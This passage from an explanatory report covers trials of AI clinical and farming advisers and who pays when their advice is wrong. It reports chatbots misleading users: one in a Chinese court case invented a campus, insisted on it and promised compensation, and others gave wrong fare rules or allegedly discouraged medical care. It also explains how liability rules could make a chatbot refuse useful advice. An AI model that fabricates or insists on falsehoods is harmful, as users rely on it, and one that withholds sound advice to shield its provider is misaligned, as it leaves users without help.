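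Patients did not clearly feel the difference. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients by telephone. Judging an adviser by what its users do next can also be misleading. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

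### Better decisions, but no clear gain for patients

In a later, larger effort to follow up patients, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). This is a cluster-randomised trial, because all of a clinician's patients belong to the same group.

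Researchers telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool helped patients.

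The reversal probably comes from an uneven mix of clinics. At the busiest one, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose failure rates are 3% with the tool and 4% without it at one clinic, and 1% and 1.5% at another. If 80% of the patients with the tool attend the first clinic and 80% of the others attend the second, the overall rates are 2.6% with the tool and 2.0% without it, so the tool looks harmful even though failure rates are lower with it at both clinics.

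Clinicians with the tool did make better decisions. In a review of 2,000 visits, they were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. The panel thought only 28% of these decisions were justified. Since so few alerts were bad, most of the unjustified decisions were probably cases of underreliance, in which clinicians did not fully act on good advice.

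Better decisions may have little effect on patients who would have recovered anyway. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up by themselves. The trial also excluded people who needed emergency treatment on arrival, some of whom had the most to lose.

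The result is also uncertain because the researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other. With only about 100 failures in each group, a few more among the missing patients could change the comparison.

### Why rare harms need large trials

The Penda team had planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. A smaller benefit would still matter to patients, but it takes far more of them to detect. If the failure rate is p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, each group needs about

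n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the bracket is 0.0344 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is about 10,800. The difference is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients.

Clustering increases the required sample size further. A clinician's habits affect all her patients, so 90 of them provide less information than 90 patients of different clinicians. The Penda team assumed that clustering would multiply the required sample size by 1.5.

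| Fall in the rate of harm | Patients per group | With clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 0.4% to 0.3% | 54,700 | 82,100 |

The last row is close to the trial's rates of death or hospital admission, which were 0.4% without the tool and 0.3% with it. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

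Following the same clinicians for longer would not have solved the problem either. The multiplier is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how alike those patients' results are. A multiplier of 1.5 with 90 patients per clinician implies that ρ is about 0.0056. At that value, 51 clinicians provide no more information than about 9,100 unrelated patients (51/0.0056), however many patients they treat. That is fewer than the 10,800 needed to detect a fall to 1.5%, so the trial would have needed more clinicians.

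Researchers can enroll fewer patients by studying those at higher risk. If treatment would fail in 10% of these patients without the tool, and the tool cut this by the same quarter, to 7.5%, about 2,000 patients per trial arm would be enough before adjusting for clustering. But the result would not show whether the tool harms people at low risk.

The independent review did not blame AI Consult for any of the serious events in the trial. This is reassuring, but the trial could have missed rare harm. When nobody in a group of n people suffers a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 4,693 patients, that is about one in 1,600. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so at that rate about 250 people would be harmed each year.

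### The Farmer.Chat trials

Farmer.Chat is now in two large trials, one in Kenya and one in Ethiopia. Neither has published results on harvests or incomes.

*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) registers the Kenyan trial, which covers 3,000 farmers in 600 villages in Nakuru County, divided into four groups of 150 villages. In the first group, the team helps farmers install Farmer.Chat and write their first questions. In the second, farmers see a short video about a local farmer, meant to raise their ambitions. Farmers in the third group get both, and those in the fourth get neither. An April 2026 amendment in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials, splits the 300 Farmer.Chat villages again. Digital Green will sign up more farmers in 100 of them, farmers will meet to compare experiences and give feedback in another 100, and nothing more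 will happen in the remaining 100.

Assigning whole villages makes sense because advice spreads. In the 60 Decibels survey, 79% of users had shared Farmer.Chat's advice with someone in the previous 30 days. If the team had assigned individual farmers, many in the comparison group would have heard the advice from a neighbour.

The main outcomes are farmers' use of advice services, knowledge, adoption of good practices and sense of control over decisions. The team will also measure production, income, consumption and food security over two seasons. The trial ends in March 2027.

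AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) describes a trial with about 2,600 farming households in 317 kebeles, the country's smallest administrative units. In 106 kebeles, extension officers learn to use the chatbot Farmer.Chat. In another 106, officers also encourage farmers to use it themselves, and the remaining 105 get neither. Comparing the first two groups should show whether farmers benefit from having the chatbot themselves when their officer already has it. The trial runs until January 2028 and measures use, knowledge, confidence in decisions, farming practices and productivity.

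The Ethiopian trial can reliably detect a rise in farm revenue only if it is about 21% or more, which is a lot to expect from advice. To detect a 7% rise, a similar trial would need about nine times as many kebeles, or roughly 2,850. A finding of "no significant effect" on revenue would therefore not show that the chatbot is useless. The trial can more easily detect changes in practices, such as a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the share of farmers using chemical fertiliser.

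Rare losses will be even harder to detect. Each group has roughly 870 households, so if bad advice ruined one farmer in 200, it would ruin about four households per group. That is too few to distinguish from the farms that fail every year for other reasons.

Other work is at an earlier stage. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that farmers in user tests in India and Kenya responded best to specific, local advice, but official results are still to come. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a Kenyan pilot that runs until January 2027 and will prepare for a full trial. In Ethiopia, the research organisation AIR surveyed 2,470 wheat farmers in 2026 to evaluate a chatbot that recommends fertiliser. AIR's *Empowering Ethiopian Farmers with Data-Driven Resources* reports strong early uptake through extension officers, but uptake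 does not measure whether farmers benefited from the recommendations.

### What a trial of uncertainty messages would add

The Farmer.Chat trials compare having the chatbot with not having it, so they can't show whether a clearer statement of the odds would have helped farmers more, or whether a warning would have prevented losses. Of the farming trials described here, only the Nigerian one, which has a chatbot that explains risk, varies what a chatbot says about its own uncertainty.

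A trial could give every village the same chatbot and vary only the message. Farmers in some villages would hear a plain instruction, such as "Plant half your beans now." Others would also hear that the rain lasts in about seven out of ten such seasons. A third group would hear both, plus what to do if they could easily buy more seed. The researchers should record the translated message each farmer heard, because the seven-in-ten figure cannot affect her decision if it was lost before it reached her.

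Testers would also have to find out which advice was wrong. Complaints are a poor guide, since farmers often cannot trace a loss to the advice. Agronomists could instead visit a random sample of fields within days of the adviser's reply and send any leaves they are unsure about to a laboratory. For advice that depends on the weather, testers would have to compare the adviser's stated odds with what happened over many places and seasons.

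This checking is most of the work. Suppose farmers follow 70% of wrong recommendations after a plain instruction, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 55%. They need about 160 wrong recommendations per group, before adjusting for clustering. The more accurate the chatbot is, the more answers they must check to find that many errors. They would need to check about 1,600 answers per group if it is wrong 10% of the time, and 3,200 if it is wrong 5% of the time.

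The researchers can reduce the number of checks by sampling more of the answers in which the chatbot has low confidence. If a fifth of all answers have low confidence and contain half of the errors, one in four low-confidence answers is wrong, and checking 640 of them per group would find about 160 errors. The researchers must still check some confident answers, because a farmer is least likely to question a confident mistake, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

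Measuring only average income would miss some of the harm. If one message leaves each of 100 farmers $10 better off, and another leaves 95 of them $20 better off and 5 of them $180 worse off, the average gain is $10 in both cases. Researchers should also report how much the worst-off 5% lost and how many families fell below a disaster level set in advance, such as having to sell a work animal or skip meals. They should measure this over several seasons, because cautious advice looks wasteful in a good season. Field workers should also look for farmers who stop answering the phone, since those who lost most may be among them.

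### Protecting the people in the trial

In the medical chatbot experiments, researchers could make half of the replies wrong because nobody acted on them. They cannot do that to a farmer deciding what to spray on her only crop, so a trial in real fields has to study the mistakes the chatbot makes by itself. If a checker finds a dangerous mistake before the farmer has acted, someone should call her at once, because preventing a poisoning matters more than the one observation the call would spoil.

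The trial also needs rules for stopping. In the Penda trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, pausing or ending the study. The team had to report serious events to the board within 48 hours. Patients arrived over three months, so the board could learn from the early ones. But farmers in a district all plant within a few weeks, so by the time a board saw failed harvests, every participant would have taken the same risk.

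A farming trial should therefore start in a few villages and base its stopping rule on the adviser's answers as well as the harvest. For example, agronomists could check the first 100 answers and pause the trial if four or more were dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous answers were 1%, this rule would stop the trial needlessly about 2% of the time. If the rate were 5%, it would stop the trial about 74% of the time, so the agronomists would have to keep checking later answers to catch the cases it missed.

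Testers also need to check whether warnings reach early users. During the first month of AI Consult, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit to a clinician who had the tool. The software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing, but these were not yet reliably visible, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Replies were also arriving late because many clinics were using the system at once, which Penda discovered only by watching clinicians at work. In a farming trial, staff could phone the first users on the day they receive advice and ask them to repeat what they heard.

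A young adult in the comparison group died after seeing a clinician, who did not have the tool, about chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software was running silently and recorded several red alerts about the heart and lungs that the clinician could not see. Korom and colleagues think that acting on them might have prevented the death. Silent alerts make a fair comparison possible, and about 40% of these visits ended with a red alert, so showing all of them would have ended the study. But researchers who record warnings about patients' lives have some duty to look at them. They could agree in advance on a short list of emergencies and send those alerts from both groups to a duty doctor, although the trial would then no longer measure the tool's effect on those emergencies.

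Patients in the 2025 study had signed only Penda's general consent form, which an ethics committee accepted because the study used routine records. For the 2026 trial, researchers asked each patient for written consent and explained that AI might be involved. Farmers deserve at least as much, with the explanation in their own language and read aloud if they cannot read it themselves. However, telling every participant that the chatbot can be wrong also communicates uncertainty, so it may shrink the differences between the groups. Researchers should accept that risk and use the same words for everyone.

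A farmer who loses money by following a trial's advice should get it back. If 1,500 farmers use the chatbot and 5% of them lose $60 each through wrong advice, full compensation would cost only $4,500. The public registrations of the two Farmer.Chat trials do not mention such payments. But farmers who know they will be repaid may take more risks, as some insured farmers in Telangana did, and the trial would then no longer show how people behave when the loss is their own. As a compromise, a trial could promise every participant, in every group, enough money to stay above the disaster level after a failed crop, whatever the cause. Farmers would still bear ordinary losses, and nobody would have to prove that the chatbot was to blame before a family received help.

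## Who answers for the loss when the advice was wrong?

Outside a trial, a farmer who loses $60 on the wrong spray gets it back only if the law or the operator's promises entitle her to it. The rules on who pays also affect the advice she gets, because they change what it costs a provider to answer, hedge or refuse.

### The provider's costs and the user's

The farmer with spotted leaves still stands to gain $100 or lose $60 by spraying. Suppose two providers each earn five cents, in fees or funding, every time their chatbot recommends something, and nothing when it doesn't. One provider never pays for losses. The other repays the $60 whenever the diagnosis was wrong, but owes nothing when its chatbot makes no recommendation. The table shows the average result of recommending the spray.

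| Chance of fungus | Farmer, before any repayment | Provider that never pays | Provider that repays wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$44 | +$0.05 | −$53.95 |
| 50% | +$20 | +$0.05 | −$29.95 |
| 95% | +$92 | +$0.05 | −$2.95 |

The provider that never pays for losses does best by recommending the spray every time, even when it is only 10% sure. The provider that repays losses does best by refusing to recommend it unless it is more than 99.9% sure, because it bears the farmer's losses and gets no share of her gains. It owes nothing if it tells her to consult her local extension officer, even if the crop then dies for lack of a spray.

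In practice, many people who lose money never claim compensation. If only one farmer in 1,000 did, a wrong diagnosis would cost the second provider an average of six cents, and it would do best financially by recommending the spray whenever the chance of fungus was above about 17%. The farmer's threshold is 37.5%, so the provider would again recommend spraying in some cases where the farmer would be better off not doing it. A charity that cares about farmers won't base its advice only on these costs, but it has to consider them to stay solvent.

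Some companies leave customers to bear the loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan does this when its AI agent causes the loss.

### What Europe's product liability law covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. Under the directive, software, including AI systems used over the internet, is a product, and its developer is a manufacturer. A free chatbot is covered if a company supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Manufacturers cannot use terms of service to exclude or cap their liability.

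A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, so a line such as "AI can make mistakes" would not protect the provider. A single wrong answer may not prove a defect, though, since few people expect a chatbot to always be right.

It is also unclear whether the directive covers AI advice. The directive excludes "information", such as the content of an e-book, and a provider could argue that a wrong pesticide dose is information, as it would be in a printed manual. An injured user could reply that the software produced the dose by running, and that under the directive software can cause damage "through its execution". The user's argument seems stronger, because the developer designs the process that generates each answer, but the courts will have to decide.

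The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after the deadline. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, unless a substantial modification, such as a major software update, makes them count as new. Some countries may miss the deadline. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reports that in September the European Commission opened proceedings against nearly all member states over other directives.

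The Commission also proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In an October debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new rules, and a leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Does a lost harvest count?

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It excludes property that people use only for professional purposes. It also excludes pure economic loss, which is money lost without injury or damage to property. If the damage is covered, so are the financial losses that follow from it. The table applies these rules to users in the EU, assuming that the chatbot was defective and caused the loss.

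| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury from a wrong dose, and her lost wages while ill | Yes |
| Vegetables grown for both the family and the market, killed by the wrong weedkiller | Probably |
| Maize grown only for sale, killed by the wrong weedkiller | No |
| Money spent on a spray that did nothing | No |
| Income lost because a farmer planted too little | No |

A farmer who eats part of her crop is therefore better protected than one who sells all of it. Seedlings that die because the chatbot told her to plant too early are a borderline case. They are property, but dry weather killed them, so the provider could argue that its advice caused her only financial loss.

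National laws on contracts or negligence may still cover losses that the directive does not. The directive does not protect Farmer.Chat's users in Kenya or Bihar, because it applies only to products supplied on the EU market.

### Medical chatbots in the United States and China

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts certain software that supports medical decisions. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the exemption covers only software that advises healthcare providers and lets them review the basis for its recommendations. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers if it meets the definition of a device. An app that diagnoses patients probably meets that definition. A general chatbot is harder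 to classify because the definition depends on the maker's intended use, and OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

The FDA is still working out how to regulate devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it asked for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers' groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. But device rules mainly determine what companies may sell, and an injured patient who wants compensation usually has to sue.

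China's general rules for generative AI also cover chatbots that give medical advice. Providers must remove illegal or harmful content but need not guarantee that every answer is accurate. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes how the Hangzhou Internet Court applied this approach in the case of a user named Liang. A chatbot had invented a university campus, insisted that it existed, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue.

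The court dismissed Liang's claim. It treated the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so he had to prove that the developer was at fault and that he had suffered harm. He could not show any harm, and the court held that a chatbot's promise does not bind its developer. The judgment is final, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. A medical case could end differently. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told Sixth Tone that courts deciding whether a provider took enough care should consider how much the content could affect users' rights.

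### A chatbot's mistake before a tribunal

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, Canada, the Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled in favour of a user over a chatbot's wrong information. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

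To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its information was wrong, that it had been careless, and that relying on the information was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The two tickets should have cost C$979.48, so the tribunal awarded the difference between that and what Moffatt had paid, C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

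Moffatt lost only money, which the EU directive would not cover, so negligence law could in principle also help a farmer who wastes $60 on a useless spray. Her case would be much harder to prove, because Moffatt had a screenshot, the airline's own page gave the correct rule, and calculating the loss took only subtraction. The tribunal also based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer, and a farmer who uses a charity's free chatbot may have no such relationship with the charity.

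### Why causation is hard to prove

Suppose a chatbot advises 100 farmers to plant too early, and 50 lose their beans. If all 100 had waited, 30 would still have lost theirs. Assuming that early planting saved nobody's crop, the advice caused 20 of the losses, but nobody can tell which 20. For each of the 50 farmers, the chance that the advice caused her loss is 20/50, or 40%. Moffatt had to prove the claim to the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". Under that standard, all 50 farmers would lose their cases if these figures were their only evidence.

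In general, if the rate of loss is r₀ without the advice and r₁ with it, the chance that the advice caused a particular loss is

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁.

The probability that the advice caused a given loss exceeds one half only if the advice more than doubles the rate of loss. A court could instead award each of the 50 farmers 40% of her loss. The provider would then pay for the equivalent of 20 crops, which is the damage its advice caused.

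The same problem arises when a diagnosis is delayed. Suppose 40 of 100 patients recover fully if doctors treat them at once, but only 15 do after a night's delay. Of the 85 who do not recover after the delay, 25 would have recovered with prompt treatment, so there is a 29% chance that the delay harmed any one of them. The patient also has to prove that she would have gone to hospital if the chatbot had advised it.

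A pending American lawsuit may test who is liable when a chatbot's advice is wrong. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Scott Winters sued in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that came before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. To link the harm to the chatbot, he will probably have to show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor and that earlier treatment would have prevented the harm.

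The EU directive makes proof easier for claimants. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose its evidence, and if the provider does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect was a likely cause. The provider can try to rebut these presumptions. It is uncertain whether a 40% chance would count as "likely".

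### Consent, records and complaints

Users should know who bears the loss before they rely on an adviser. Researchers obtained patients' written consent in the second Penda trial. A farming service could instead play a message in the user's language before her first question:

"A computer answers your questions here, and it can be wrong. If you lose money by following its advice, we do not pay you back, unless we gave you a wrong dose. We keep your questions and our answers for three years. You can call this number free of charge to complain."

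A farmer with no other adviser may agree to any terms, so her consent is weak evidence that she thinks them fair. Asking for her consent should inform her without removing her right to claim for a loss. In the EU, her consent could not remove that right anyway.

Stored records can show what the chatbot told the farmer. Digital Green already keeps farmers' questions and Farmer.Chat's replies. A complete record would also include the original recording, its transcription and translation, the documents the software retrieved and the version of the model. Without the recording, nobody could discover that "mushroom" had become "mosquito". The farmer also needs her own copy, such as a text message after each call, because the provider may have a reason to lose an embarrassing record. The EU directive partly discourages such losses, because a court presumes that a product is defective if it cannot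 keep logs that the law requires.

Complaint channels need an independent decision-maker. Air Canada admitted to Moffatt that its chatbot had used "misleading words", but offered only a C$200 coupon. The tribunal then decided the case on documents alone. Moffatt had no lawyer and paid C$125 in fees, which the airline had to refund. Even so, the decision came 15 months after the flights, and a smallholder could not sensibly risk such a fee to recover $60. A farming service could pay an outside agronomist to settle small complaints by telephone, and keep the line open until after the harvest. If the agronomist confirms that a dose was wrong, the operator can search its records and warn every other farmer who received it.

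### Insurance and guarantees

Insurance can avoid the need to prove what caused a loss by paying after an event that anyone can verify. The insurance in the Telangana trial paid when the monsoon was late, so farmers did not have to show why their crops had failed. But such a policy does not cover a loss caused by a wrong dose in a year of good rain.

Compensation schemes for medicines offer a closer model. Some EU countries compensate people harmed by a drug even if it was not defective. The EU's Product Liability Directive also allows member states to create funds for victims who cannot recover money from anyone liable, preferably without using public revenue. A similar fund for AI advice could pay victims a fixed sum without requiring a lawsuit.

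A provider could also guarantee its advice. The company would have to make the promise itself, since the Hangzhou court did not treat the chatbot's offer as binding. The cost would depend on what the guarantee covers. Suppose one answer in 100 leads a farmer to take a costly step, and one in ten of those steps is a mistake that costs her $60. Repaying every such loss would add six cents to the average cost of an answer, which is now under four cents for Digital Green. For eight million answers, the repayments would total $480,000.

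A narrower guarantee could cover only errors that a reviewer can confirm from the record, such as a dose above the legal limit or a banned product. If one costly step in 100 involved such an error, the guarantee would add 0.6 cents to the cost of each answer, or $48,000 over eight million answers. It should also cover answers that leave out essential warnings, such as when to seek urgent care, because otherwise the provider could save money by saying less.

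### Would liability end free services?

Companies often argue that strict rules would deprive people of useful tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly designed device rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. The Hangzhou court gave a similar reason for rejecting strict liability, which it thought could hinder innovation.

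The objection is a good argument against making a free service pay for every wrong answer. At a 95% chance of fungus, the provider in the first table would lose $2.95 by giving advice worth $92 to the farmer. If the service closed, the only person she could ask might be a shopkeeper who profits from selling her a spray. The objection is much weaker against a guarantee that costs 0.6 cents per answer. Exempting free services from all liability would leave the poorest users to pay for mistakes the provider could have prevented, such as a dose ten times too strong.

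Under the EU directive, an injured person can claim from the maker of a defective component as well as from the maker of the whole product. If a defective language model caused the harm, its developer could therefore have to pay, so the cost need not fall on the farming charity that runs the service. The developer is usually far richer than such a charity.

Foundations and governments that fund free advisers could also correct the operator's incentive to keep the chatbot silent. For example, a funder could pay the operator ten cents for each right recommendation to spray, take back six cents for each wrong one, and pay nothing when the chatbot abstains. If this were the operator's only income from such advice, it would earn most by recommending the spray whenever the chance of fungus was above 37.5%, the farmer's own threshold. Agronomists would have to check a random sample of the recommendations.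 The funder, not the operator, should then pay for the guarantee, because charging the operator twice for the same mistakes would make it too cautious again.
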